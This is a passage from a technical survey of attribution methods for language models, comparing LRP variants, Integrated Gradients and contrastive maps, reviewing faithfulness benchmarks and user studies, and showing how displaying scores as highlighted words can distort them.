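Two models that respond identically to every possible text could produce different highlights because they multiply in a different order. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ were words, one map could show that the first word mattered twice as much as the third, and the other map could show the reverse. Each map may correctly describe the order in which its own program multiplies, but a person who reads a highlighted passage wants to know which words mattered to the answer, and questioning the models would not reveal which map was right. A high score therefore depends on both the model and the rules for dividing relevance. To treat it as a fact about the model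 alone, a user would need separate evidence, such as what happens when someone deletes the word.

### Relevance for position

A transformer has no built-in way to represent word order, so its designers must supply each token's position. BERT adds a list of numbers representing the position to the token's embedding. Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys by angles that depend on position. *Revisiting LRP* (Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues, 2025) argues that all earlier LRP rules for transformers fail to pass relevance to this positional information.

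Bakish and colleagues construct an attention head for two tokens. It has no softmax, all the weights that multiply the words are zero, and its output depends only on position and a bias. Existing rules give both tokens a score of zero. They call this unfaithful because it hides the role of position. However, changing either word would not change the output, so zero is the right score for the words themselves. A map of word scores can therefore leave out the cause of an output even when every score is defensible.

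Their fix, PA-LRP, scores pairs of a word and a position. Where a model adds the two at the input, the epsilon rule divides the relevance between them. In three sizes of an image transformer, position received about 17, 22 and 9 per cent of the total. The older rules do not always lose position's share, though. Ali and colleagues tested conservation on embeddings that already included position, so its share stayed in the total and counted towards the word's score.

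For rotated queries and keys, PA-LRP collects position relevance separately in each layer. It then adds the position scores to the word scores and discards negative parts, so the final map cannot show evidence against an answer. Because the two scores are combined, a user who sees "founder" highlighted could not tell whether the word itself or its position mattered.

Bakish and colleagues tested the scores by changing a text's tokens in order of relevance and measuring the effect on the model. On one such measure, where higher is better, PA-LRP scored 0.377 and AttnLRP 0.365 on multiple-choice questions with LLaMA 3-8B. Position scores alone reached 0.374. This is more likely because PA-LRP calculates position scores from the relevance of the rotated queries and keys, which also carry information about the words, than because word order alone matters that much.

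### The case for LRP

LRP's most obvious advantage is speed, since it needs only one run of the model and one backward pass of the kind used to compute gradients, while IG and leave-one-out scores need many runs. Arras and colleagues showed that AttnLRP, like conservative LRP, is equivalent to Gradient × Input on a slightly altered model. For instance, to halve the relevance of a product, the program splits the product into two equal halves and treats one as a constant. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) uses this form of AttnLRP to score the inputs of forecasting models.

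LRP also doesn't require users to choose a baseline, although its rules contain similar choices. The Shapley argument for equal shares compares each factor with zero, and Achtibat and colleagues derive their normalisation rule by approximating the layer around zero. These choices are the same for every text, so nobody can adjust them to make a particular map look good. However, someone still has to pick a version of LRP, and image models often need another rule with a setting that developers must tune.

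Unlike IG, LRP can require new rules for new model designs. Lee and Millan Arias note in *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) that LXT, the software library for AttnLRP, needs a customised copy of each model it supports. They instead define rules for 47 basic operations, such as addition, which covered nearly every step in 15 architectures. Their suggested rule for addition splits relevance in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. If the contributions are 6 and −2 and the relevance is 4, the epsilon rule gives shares of 6 and −2, while their rule gives 3 and 1, so the second input now counts in favour of the result instead of against it.

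LRP's access to a model's internal layers may be its greatest strength for researchers. It scores every neuron it passes on the way to the tokens, with no extra runs. Achtibat and colleagues gave Phi-1.5, a small language model from Microsoft, a sentence about where ice bears live, which it completed with "Arctic". AttnLRP identified a neuron that responds to text about cold. When they switched this neuron off and strongly activated another one associated with sweets, the model placed the bears in a candy store. Changing the neurons tests whether they can affect the answer, which a map of word scores does not do. AttnLRP can also search the queries and keys inside attention, which conservative LRP does not score.

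## What changes when the question is why this answer and not another?

A contrastive attribution divides up the gap between two logits instead of a single logit:

Δ = (logit of the token the model chose) − (logit of the foil).

For BERT's answer about Genghis Khan, Δ could be the logit for an answer beginning at "founder" minus the logit for one beginning at "Khagan". A word with a positive contrastive score widened the gap in favour of "founder", and one with a negative score narrowed it. A score of zero means the word contributed equally to both logits.

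Softmax turns logits into probabilities, so the size of Δ determines the odds between the two tokens. As Tan and colleagues note, a gap of 1 corresponds to odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of the chosen token. As in an ordinary map, the contrastive scores add up to Δ except for the effects of biases in LRP and the baseline in IG. In IG, if the model already favours one answer by 0.5 on the blank input, no word gets credit for that 0.5.

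### One map minus another

A contrastive map equals the ordinary map for the chosen answer minus the ordinary map for the foil. For IG, this follows from the linearity axiom, provided both maps use the same baseline and number of steps.

In the last layer, each logit is a weighted sum of the numbers in the model's final representation of the text. If the stabiliser ε is negligible, LRP gives each of these numbers relevance equal to its value times its weight. The gap between two logits is also a weighted sum, whose weights are the differences between the two logits' weights, so the relevance for the gap is the difference between the relevances for the two logits. In earlier layers, conservative LRP and AttnLRP both multiply the incoming relevance by factors that depend only on the model's activations for this text. Those factors are the same whichever logit one explains, so each word's relevance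 for the gap is also the difference between its relevances for the two logits.

The stabiliser, ε, matters when the two logits are close. With logits of 8 and 7.9 and an ε of 0.1, each ordinary map loses about 1 per cent of its total in the last layer. The gap is only 0.1, so a map computed directly from the gap loses half of its total.

The table below uses invented numbers for three words in the Genghis Khan item and three places where BERT's answer could begin.

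| Word | "founder" | "Khagan" | "Ögedei" | "founder" minus "Khagan" | "founder" minus "Ögedei" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| posthumously | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| declared | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| title | 1 | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Total | 8 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 2 |

"Posthumously" contributes more than any other word to both "founder" and "Khagan", yet its contrastive score is zero, so the map that compares them doesn't highlight it. A user could easily conclude that the word was irrelevant, even though a word with a contrastive score of zero can decide what the model answers. Suppose that deleting a word lowered each logit by that word's score. Without "posthumously", "founder" would have a logit of 4, "Khagan" 3 and "Ögedei" 5, so BERT would switch to "Ögedei".

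This cancellation helps readers who want to know why the model gave one answer instead of another. In the "barking" example, it removes the credit for "from", which makes the role of "dog" easier to see. But readers who want to know which text the answer depends on lose part of the evidence.

The sign of a score can also mislead users. "Title" has a score of −1 against "Khagan" even though it raised the logit for "founder", because it raised the logit for "Khagan" more. Conversely, a word that lowered the logit for "founder" by 1 and the logit for "Khagan" by 3 would get a contrastive score of +2, and a user might take the word as evidence that "founder" was right.

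Some methods called contrastive rescale the maps before subtracting them. In one version of their method, Gu and colleagues scaled the "zebra" and "not zebra" maps to the same total, subtracted one from the other, and set negative scores to zero. With "founder" and "Khagan" as the only two classes, this would give "posthumously" 0, "declared" 1.86 and "title" 0, so the evidence for "Khagan" would disappear as well. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) divides each IG map by its overall size before subtracting. That would give the three words −0.09, 0.37 and −0.24, and "posthumously" would appear to favour "Khagan" slightly.

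### Choosing the foil

When the foil changes to "Ögedei" in the last column of the table, "posthumously" has the highest score and "declared" has none, although BERT's answer and the text stay the same. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (2021) illustrates this with a short biography, where asking why a model chose "dentist" rather than "accountant" can lead to a different explanation from asking why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon". A contrastive map is therefore hard to interpret unless the screen also shows the foil.

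A person can choose that foil, or a program can take the model's second-ranked output, as Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh did for models that sort texts into a few categories. The automatic method works less well for free text or for answers taken from a passage. BERT's second-ranked answer might begin one word before "founder", in which case the map would show why the answer starts where it does rather than why "Khagan" scored lower. If the two top-ranked answers are both wrong, the map shows why one wrong answer scored higher than the other.

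Users could also name their own foil. A user who suspects that the title was "Khagan" could ask for that comparison and see which words led BERT to favor its own answer. But the user must already have an alternative in mind, and the map would still not show which answer is correct.

Long answers pose a further problem, because a single pair of tokens captures only the point where two answers diverge. *GrAInS* (2025), a method for steering language models, applies IG to a model's preference for one output over another in preference data. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) also uses IG to explain the gap between two logits, but divides the gap among concepts extracted from the network's activations instead of among words.

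The method in *CELL your Model* (Luss, Miehling and Dhurandhar, 2024) searches for a small edit to the prompt that changes the response in a specified way, such as making it contradict the original, so it needs no foil token. In one example, Llama 3.1 gave the opposite answer when the prompt asked about "conservatism" instead of "right-wing conservatism". The user sees a real second response, which may be easier to understand than a set of scores. Luss and colleagues had a language model judge the edited prompts because human evaluation was expensive, so their results do not show whether people find the edited prompts helpful.

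### Contrastive LRP on real failures

Tan and colleagues made AttnLRP maps of models' failures on standard benchmarks. In each map, the foil was a token that would have corrected the model's mistake. They mainly studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, but also examined successive training checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Think. All of these models are small by current standards.

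| Benchmark | Task | Failures collected | Average input, in tokens | Failures with a usable pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions | 265 | 54 | 20.8% |
| GAIA2 | Multi-step tasks with software tools | 300 | 12,374 | 17.0% |
| MATH | Mathematics problems | 91 | 116 | 40.7% |
| EvalPlus | Writing code | 270 | 169 | 19.6% |

To get a usable pair, Tan and colleagues first located the earliest token at which the output went wrong. Four large language models proposed candidates, and human annotators checked the cases where at least two models agreed. The researchers then searched the failing model's ten most probable tokens at that point for one that would put the output back on a correct course. If there was none, they searched a larger model's top ten, and if that also failed, they chose a token by hand. They also required the two tokens' logits to differ by more than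 1, partly so that small numerical errors could not account for the gap.

The search for a foil eliminated 67 per cent of failures on IFEval and 68 per cent on GAIA2. On EvalPlus, 43 per cent were eliminated earlier because nobody could identify the first wrong token.

This procedure requires knowing what a correct continuation looks like. Developers running a benchmark usually know this, but users asking a question usually do not. A user who did know could reject a wrong answer without a map.

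Tan and colleagues also tried three other plausible pairs for each of 12 failures. On average, 7.5 of the ten words with the highest positive scores stayed the same. The maps therefore seem fairly stable across sensible foils, but this does not show that an automatic choice, such as the model's second most probable token, would give similar maps.

For failures that did have a pair, the highlighted input suggested a cause in most cases on IFEval, GAIA2 and EvalPlus. Most commonly, the model gave too little weight to words that should have mattered. In one IFEval case, the prompt asked for a Japanese travel itinerary in a Shakespearean style, without commas. The smallest Qwen3 model wrote "In the land of thy golden halls" and then a comma, where "and" would have obeyed the instruction. The word "commas" in the prompt counts against writing a comma, so its score should have been negative. It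 was not negative in this model, but it clearly was in the 4-billion-parameter model.

The clue in this map is that "commas" is not highlighted, and a reader can notice this only by knowing that it should be. That is easy when the instruction is about punctuation, but it would be much harder with a passage on an unfamiliar subject, where the reader does not know which words should matter.

Even specialists struggled to interpret the maps consistently. Two annotators, who could see both the wrong token and its correction, judged whether each failure was explained by the input highlights, by a more detailed layer-by-layer analysis, or by neither. Before discussing their criteria, they agreed on 71 per cent of IFEval cases, 50 per cent of MATH cases and 47 per cent of EvalPlus cases. After the discussion, agreement on EvalPlus reached 88 per cent.

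Many MATH failures stayed unexplained even after the layer-by-layer analysis. In one, the smallest model had to continue the decimal expansion of 1.0175 to the power of 20 after "1.4" and wrote 0 instead of 1. Scores on the digits of the problem do not show how the network did the calculation or where it went wrong. Tan and colleagues suggest that such errors need analysis at the level of individual neurons.

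In another MATH failure, most of the preference for the wrong token came from the marker at the beginning of the text, and very little came from the model's written reasoning. The heatmaps in this work show such markers in grey and leave them out when scaling the colours, because attention sinks often give them very large scores. The brightest word may therefore have contributed only a small part of Δ.

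The scores did identify tokens that affected the errors. In 60 failures, Tan and colleagues masked tokens in order of their score until the model no longer preferred the wrong answer token. They had to mask an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with conservative LRP and 3.7 with plain gradients. However, this does not mean that the model then chose the right token.

Developers can also use a fixed pair of tokens to compare models. The larger Qwen3 models corrected most of the smallest model's IFEval errors, and the total score of the instruction words changed from slightly positive to clearly negative. Scores also moved towards the correct token as Olmo's training progressed. Part of this shift is arithmetic, because Δ is negative once a model prefers the correct token, and the scores then tend to add up to a negative number whatever the model has learned. The finding about instruction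 words is more informative, because the change could have come from other parts of the prompt instead.

### Earlier comparisons with ordinary maps

Two older studies involving people compared contrastive maps with ordinary ones. Both used models now far behind the state of the art.

Yin and Neubig added a foil to plain gradients, Gradient × Input and leave-one-out scores, but not to IG or LRP. They first tested the maps on grammar, where the relevant evidence is known. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason to prefer "themselves" to "herself". For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive maps generally highlighted such words more than ordinary maps did, and the advantage tended to grow as the evidence got farther from the predicted word. Some of the ordinary maps did no better than random scores.

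Ten graduate students in machine learning then took part in a user study. They saw a text and two possible next words, usually with a map, and guessed which word GPT-2 had considered more likely. GPT-2 was right in half of the examples. The students made 4,000 guesses in total.

| Map shown | Correct guesses | Correct guesses when GPT-2 was wrong | Maps judged useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4% | 48.3% | – |
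| Gradient × Input | 64.0% | 49.8% | 62.1% |
| Contrastive Gradient × Input | 65.6% | 52.3% | 63.9% |
| Leave-one-out | 63.1% | 47.3% | 46.5% |
| Contrastive leave-one-out | 64.6% | 52.3% | 64.9% |

Adding a foil raised accuracy by about 1.5 percentage points. Yin and Neubig report that this gain is statistically significant in a model that allows for differences between participants and between word pairs. But each condition had only about 800 guesses, so the gain is 12 or 13 more correct guesses. In a simple comparison of two groups of that size, such a gap would often arise by chance. In the leave-one-out condition, the foil raised the share of maps that participants called useful by 18 points, much more than it raised their accuracy. When GPT-2 was wrong, participants did little better than chance with any of the maps.

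The task was also easier in one respect than checking a real answer, because the screen always showed both candidates and participants did not have to think of a foil. They predicted which one GPT-2 would choose and did not have to judge whether that choice was right.

In *Rather a Nurse than a Physician*, Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues (2023) applied conservative LRP to the difference between two logits in three families of text classifiers they had trained. When the models sorted biographies into five medical professions, contrastive and ordinary maps were often very similar. The rank correlations between them were 0.88 to 0.93 for RoBERTa, 0.74 to 0.78 for GPT-2 and 0.38 to 0.62 for T5, which produces its label as text.

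For RoBERTa models that classified reviews as positive or negative, the correlation was above 0.99. With only two labels, evidence for one is usually evidence against the other, so the foil's map is roughly the chosen label's map with the signs reversed, and subtracting it just doubles the scores.

The two kinds of map were also more alike when the model's confidence in its label was higher. A foil therefore tends to change the highlights most when two answers are close, and less when the model is wrong with high confidence.

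Eberle and colleagues also asked people to mark the words that explained a profession in 100 biographies. People marked eight words on average when asked, for example, why someone was a nurse, and four when asked why the person was a nurse rather than a physician. Contrastive maps did not match these shorter selections any better than ordinary maps. Eberle and colleagues conclude that people do not necessarily explain things contrastively by default, though they expect foils to be more useful for text generation, where a model chooses among many more outputs. Their comparison measured plausibility, and nobody used the maps to judge whether a label was correct.

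No published user study appears to have tested contrastive LRP on language-model answers. A more recent study, *CafGa* (2025), asked participants which of three attributions best informed them of a model's decision logic and correctness. The attributions came from other participants and two automatic methods, neither of which was contrastive LRP. It is therefore unknown whether a map of why BERT preferred "founder" to "Khagan" would help readers reject the answer or make them more likely to accept it.

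## Do the highest-scoring words actually drive the model's answer?

A saliency map shows what a model relied on only if high-scoring words affect the output more than low-scoring ones. Researchers check this in three main ways.

One way to check is to measure how well a map's scores correlate with leave-one-out scores. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of scores rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

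Another is the removal test, which takes out many tokens in order of their score. If the highest-scoring tokens go first and the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Starting with the lowest-scoring tokens should leave the output high for longer. Some tests make a single cut instead. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, use two of these, where T is the set of top-scoring tokens:

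- Comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without T). A large drop means that the model needed these tokens.
- Sufficiency = f(x) − f(T alone). A small drop means that these tokens were nearly enough by themselves.

Researchers can also choose texts in which they already know the decisive word, usually because grammar determines it, and check whether the map gives that word a high score.

These tests can disagree without any of them being wrong. If a review calls a film "wonderful" twice, deleting either one may change little, so both get low leave-one-out scores. Deleting both may change the verdict, so a map that ranks both highly does well on a removal test. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* therefore defines faithfulness relative to a chosen set of interventions, whose effects the scores must predict within a stated tolerance. A map could be faithful to the deletion of single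 words but not to the deletion of whole clauses.

### BERT on film reviews

You et al. tested IG and both versions of LRP on two BERT models that classify film reviews as positive or negative. One model classified single sentences from the SST dataset, and the other classified full-length reviews from IMDB. They removed tokens by blocking the model's attention to them, then measured the change in the logit of the predicted class. For the IMDB removal curves, they removed tokens in blocks of 16 to save computation.

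In the table below, the removal gap is the average output when the lowest-scoring tokens are removed first, minus the average output when the highest-scoring tokens are removed first. A higher gap is better, and a random order would give an average gap of zero.

| Method | SST: correlation with leave-one-out | SST: removal gap | IMDB: correlation with leave-one-out | IMDB: removal gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
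| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| Conservative LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out itself | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

The removal gaps for SST and IMDB cannot be compared with each other. *Normalized AOPC* (2024) shows that the best and worst possible scores on such tests depend on the model, so a higher score for one model does not necessarily mean its map is more faithful.

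IG did badly on every measure. Its scores had almost no relationship with leave-one-out scores, and on IMDB its ranking was worse than a random one, since removing the words it scored highest did less damage than removing the words it scored lowest. The paper by You and colleagues does not state the baseline or number of steps used for IG, so the results apply only to the version tested, and another might have done better.

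Conservative LRP agreed best with leave-one-out scores, but only moderately. A correlation of 0.52 means that the map accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in those scores, and 0.26 means about 7 per cent. On the longer reviews, the two versions of LRP agreed with them almost equally.

AttnLRP had a larger removal gap than conservative LRP on SST because removing its highest-scoring words first lowered the average output further, to 0.05 compared with 0.22. Conservative LRP did better when the lowest-scoring words were removed first, keeping the average output at 1.00 compared with 0.88. On IMDB, conservative LRP did better on both parts of the test, though only slightly when the lowest-scoring words were removed first.

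Leave-one-out scores produced a smaller removal gap than either version of LRP, and on IMDB the gap was less than half as large. Long reviews tend to repeat their verdict in different words, which would explain why testing one word at a time misses so much. A map that disagrees with leave-one-out scores may still be good for finding groups of words that matter together.

You and colleagues suspected that AttnLRP's rule for softmax caused its lower agreement with leave-one-out scores, so they switched to the conservative treatment of attention in some layers. On SST, this raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.55 when done in the last six of BERT's 12 layers, but only to 0.29 when done in the first six. On IMDB, no such combination got above 0.30. The softmax rule therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement on short sentences, but something else limits agreement on longer texts. A mixture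 with AttnLRP's rules in the first two layers and the conservative rules elsewhere also did better on removal than either pure version, with a gap of 0.95 on SST.

In a separate experiment, they built two small networks that compute the same function but multiply in a different order, as in the example of three factors. Both networks used attention without softmax, shared the same weights and classified handwritten digits with 85 per cent accuracy. IG gave identical scores for the two networks, so it passed the test of implementation invariance. AttnLRP's scores for one network had a correlation of only 0.79 with its scores for the other. But IG's scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out scores, so the pixels it scored higher tended to matter less when removed. AttnLRP's correlations with leave-one-out scores were 0.07 and −0.07.

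The averages may also reflect how You et al. rescaled each map to make its scores add up to 1. If a map's original total is negative, rescaling reverses the sign of every score in it, and therefore the sign of the correlation for that text. The paper does not report how often this happened.

They also acknowledge that their evidence comes from BERT, a toy calculation and a small linear-attention network, and may not carry over to other designs. They add that blocking attention to a word can create an unfamiliar input, which may distort the leave-one-out scores. Shilpika and colleagues avoid blanks by averaging over every token that could take the word's place, weighting each by the probability the model assigns it. This requires a calculation for every token in the vocabulary at every position, which takes many hours of computing time.

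### Sentences where the subject decides the verb

In English, a verb's subject determines whether it is singular or plural. In "the keys to the cabinet are", "keys" requires "are" even though "cabinet" is closer. Arras and colleagues used this rule to build a benchmark of about 29,000 examples from natural text, with a parser to identify each verb's subject. For the examples the model got right, they attributed the difference between the logits of the correct and incorrect verb forms to the input words and checked where the subject ranked among them.

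The table gives the share of examples in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

| Model | Conservative LRP | AttnLRP | Plain gradient | Gradient × Input | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 68.8% | 77.5% | 77.5% | 29.2% | 8.0% |
| BERT-large | 56.0% | 64.1% | 55.5% | 21.2% | 8.0% |
| GPT-2 small | 73.8% | 70.5% | 59.2% | 26.2% | 27.7% |
| GPT-2 XL | 82.3% | 77.9% | 57.9% | 32.1% | 27.7% |
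| Llama-3.2-1B | 69.0% | 88.4% | 28.3% | 36.5% | 24.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 27.5% | 37.7% | 24.1% |

Both versions of LRP did far better than random scores on every model. AttnLRP did better than conservative LRP on BERT and Llama 3 but worse on GPT-2. A third method, ALTI-Logit, beat both on GPT-2 but did much worse than AttnLRP on Llama 3. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the results varied so much between model families with similar components.

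Even when the subject ranks high, a user would see most of the map's highlighting on other words. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject received 39 per cent of all the positive relevance under AttnLRP and 22 per cent under conservative LRP. The highest share for either version on any model was 41 per cent.

The sign of a score did not show which word was decisive either. One of the measures was based on the assumption that the subject should have a positive score and every other word a zero or negative one. Both versions of LRP did worse on this measure than random scores, because they gave positive scores to many other words. Arras and colleagues conclude that the assumption is mistaken.

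They left IG out because developers normally have no correct map for tuning its settings. This benchmark supplies something close to one, so it could have shown how much IG depends on those settings. However, a developer could not assume that the best settings for verbs would suit other questions.

Even here, the "correct" map rests on the assumption that the model chooses the verb form using the word that grammatically determines it. The model may instead use another clue, such as "these" or "many" before the noun, and a faithful map would then score lower for highlighting that clue. Restricting the test to correct predictions makes this less likely, but the benchmark then provides little evidence about wrong answers, which users most need to detect.

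Mistakes in a benchmark's labels can affect scores as much as the choice of method. An earlier benchmark of this kind labeled the first subject in a sentence as the decisive word, even when it belonged to a different verb. Correcting the labels raised ALTI-Logit's score on GPT-2 small from about 0.60 to 0.81 on a measure of how highly the method ranks the subject.

### What completeness does not guarantee

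*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that IG's axioms do not guarantee correct answers to some common questions about a model. The results cover every method that is both complete and linear, including IG and SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. Linearity here means only that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input's score must depend only on that input's function.

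Four functions of a single input x show the problem. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the real input is 2. Because there is only one input, completeness requires its score to equal the output at 2 minus the output at 0.

| How the output changes as x goes from 0 to 2 | Score of x | What a small increase above 2 does, if the trend continues |
|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily from 0 to 2 | 2 | Raises the output |
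| Rises from 0 to 3 at x = 1, then falls to 2 | 2 | Lowers the output |
| Rises from 0 to 2 at x = 1, then stays flat | 2 | Changes nothing |
| Falls from 2 to 1 at x = 1, then rises to 2 | 0 | Raises the output |

The first three functions get the same score but behave differently near the real input. The first and last behave the same way there but get different scores. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing an input would raise the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output is insensitive to that input.

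The main theorem generalises this. Suppose a user wants to decide between two claims about a model's behaviour near the real input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "the output falls with it". The user may apply any rule at all to the score. Bilodeau and colleagues define specificity as the probability of a correct decision when the first claim is true, and sensitivity as the same probability when the second is true, each for the worst case among the possible models. They prove that

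specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

A coin toss gets ½ + ½ = 1, so in this worst-case sense no rule based on the score can beat guessing. The proof constructs a model for each of the two kinds of local behaviour, adjusting the models' outputs far from the real input until both get the same score.

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of changes the user is asking about, and that the possible models include functions made of straight pieces, like those in the table. Neural networks of reasonable size can represent such functions. But the theorem concerns what a score can guarantee across all the possible models, and training might produce models for which scores are more informative.

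Bilodeau and colleagues tested attribution methods on small networks trained on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, but no text. They used each method's scores to infer whether a feature should go up or down to raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images.

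The theorems do not cover LRP, whose scores depend on how the network carries out its calculation and do not add up to a difference from a baseline. Falling outside the theorems does not give LRP a guarantee of its own. The theorems also do not directly address deleting a word, which replaces the word with a blank rather than changing it slightly. Completeness is little help with deletion either. In the earlier example of x₁·x₂ at (2, 3), IG gave each input a score of 3, although setting either one to zero removes the whole output of 6.

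IG recovers a linear model's behaviour exactly, and a gradient correctly describes the effect of a sufficiently tiny change. In other cases, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. They prove that this works when there is a limit on how steeply the output can change. In their example with ten features, about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms. A person who wants to know about one word in a passage can ask the much smaller question of whether the answer changes when that word is removed or replaced with a particular other word.

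### Tests on models that write text

In 2026 several groups tested IG on decoder-only models, which generate text from left to right, though mostly on models well behind the state of the art.

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found a fault in an existing test. The test uses each token's score as the probability of keeping that token, then blanks tokens at random according to those probabilities. An attribution map with higher scores overall therefore keeps more of the text, which makes it look better on sufficiency. On IMDB reviews with a Llama model, random scores kept 80 words on average and IG kept 18. As expected, random scores did better on sufficiency, with 0.132 against 0.089 for IG (higher is better).

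Huang and Chan's corrected test adjusts the scores so that every method keeps the same expected share of the text. On five datasets with Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, IG beat random scores on average sufficiency, 0.504 to 0.427 for one model and 0.458 to 0.365 for the other. On average comprehensiveness, IG won 0.864 to 0.779 for one model but tied at 0.499 for the other. On SST, random scores beat seven of the eight attribution methods on comprehensiveness for one model and all eight for the other. Huang and Chan used only 16 steps for IG, fewer than its designers usually needed, so their results may understate IG's performance.

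In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) joined a science passage containing the answer to a question with an irrelevant passage from a story, then compared the scores on the science evidence with those on the story. IG gave the story higher scores on all four models tested, with results between −0.28 and −0.41.

However, the paper reports results from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, which do not fit its own definition. HETA's scores are never negative and should add up to 1 after rescaling, so its result could not exceed 1. The comparison of IG with other methods is therefore weak evidence. The paper also relies on the kind of random-blanking test that Huang and Chan criticise. IG beat a method called ReAGent on that test's version of comprehensiveness on all three datasets with the model GPT-J, but ReAGent scored far higher than IG on the passages with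 known evidence.

IG's results also depend heavily on the task. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) masked tokens according to their IG scores and combined two measures of the effect into a total, where higher is better. IG scored 61.6 on SQuAD questions, 14.6 on completing factual statements and 11.1 on IMDB reviews. The answer to a SQuAD question often depends on a few words in one sentence, whereas the sentiment of a review is spread over many. IG may therefore work better on questions like the one about Genghis Khan than its results on film reviews suggest.

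LRP received less attention in these comparisons. Its two versions performed about equally well in the masking test by Tan and colleagues. No single test has compared IG with both versions of LRP on a recent decoder-only model using questions like those a user would ask.

A developer therefore cannot choose a method from a single benchmark. On BERT, Conservative LRP agrees better than AttnLRP with leave-one-out scores but is worse at finding a verb's subject. The ranking on the subject test also changes between BERT and GPT-2. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* cites earlier work in which the method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked lowest on another. It recommends using several different measures and reporting where they disagree.

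### What a user may infer from a highlighted word

The words highlighted in an LRP map, as a group, probably influenced the output more than the unhighlighted words did. LRP did better than a random order in every removal test by You and colleagues, and it ranked verbs' subjects far above chance. For IG, even this modest conclusion needs separate evidence for the particular model, task and settings.

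Drawing a conclusion about a single word is much riskier. If the conservative LRP map of the Genghis Khan passage tracked leave-one-out scores about as well as such maps did for IMDB reviews, a bright highlight on "posthumously" would be weak evidence that deleting the word would have any effect. A user also couldn't safely assume that an unhighlighted word doesn't matter, because conservative LRP assigns no relevance to words for directing attention to other words.

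A word can also affect the answer without being evidence for it. *Explainable AI needs formalization* discusses inputs called suppressors, which have no statistical link to what a model predicts but help it cancel out noise. Suppose one instrument measures a signal plus background noise, and a second measures only the noise. A good model subtracts the second reading from the first. Both IG and LRP give the second reading a non-zero score, even though it contains no information about the signal by itself. Removing it would make the prediction worse, so that score would count as faithful under the tests in this section.

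A user who needs to know whether a word mattered learns more by editing the passage than by reading its highlights. Deleting "posthumously declared" and asking again takes one run of the model. If BERT still answers "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", those words were not necessary for its answer, though they may have contributed along with others. If the answer changes, the cause was either the loss of those words or the gap left in the sentence, and replacing them with other natural wording can help show which.

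## What is lost when scores become highlighted text on a screen?

Tests of faithfulness use an attribution's numerical scores, but a user sees only coloured words. To produce the colours, a developer has to combine, rescale and discard scores, and each step can change which words stand out.

### From BERT's scores to 15 highlighted words

For both IG and conservative LRP, Pafla and colleagues turned the maps for the start and end of BERT's answer into a single display in four steps:

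1. They averaged the maps, because they thought participants would find one map easier to interpret than two.
2. They combined the scores of word pieces wherever BERT had split a word.
3. They averaged the score of each punctuation mark with that of the nearest word.
4. They displayed only the 15 most significant scores.

The table below uses invented scores for four words in the Genghis Khan passage. Suppose the screen has room for two highlighted words instead of 15.

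| Word | Score for the start, "founder" | Score for the end, "dynasty" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| declared | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| posthumously | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Yuan | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| title | −5 | −1 | −3 |

A program that keeps the two highest averages will highlight "posthumously" and "Yuan". It drops "declared", which contributed more than any other word to the start of the answer, because its negative score for the end cancels most of that contribution. Programs usually choose the start and end whose logits have the highest sum, so the average is a fair summary of the overall choice, but it does not explain well why the answer began at "founder" and not at "Khagan".

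Combining the scores of word pieces involves a similar choice. If BERT splits "Khagan" into pieces that score 3, 1 and −1, their sum is 3 and their mean is 1. Summing preserves the total, but words with many pieces have more chances to build up a large score. Averaging avoids this, but the word scores no longer add up to the token total.

The punctuation step can highlight a word that scored 0. If an opening bracket scores 4 and the next word scores 0, both end up with 2. In the real map of this passage, one highlight covered "father (as he was also". Participants could not tell whether "as" was highlighted because of its own score or the bracket's.

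Pafla and colleagues chose to highlight 15 words because people who highlighted passages to explain their own answers had marked 14.6 words on average. The overlap between conservative LRP and these human maps also levelled off at about 15 words. They hoped this cutoff would make the machine maps more "human-like". It makes the maps more plausible, but it also hides how widely the scores were spread. If the top 15 words in a 150-word passage score 2 each and the other 135 score 0.5 each, the highlighted words hold only 31 per cent of the total, but the screen would look the same if they held 90 per cent.

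### Colours, negative scores and special tokens

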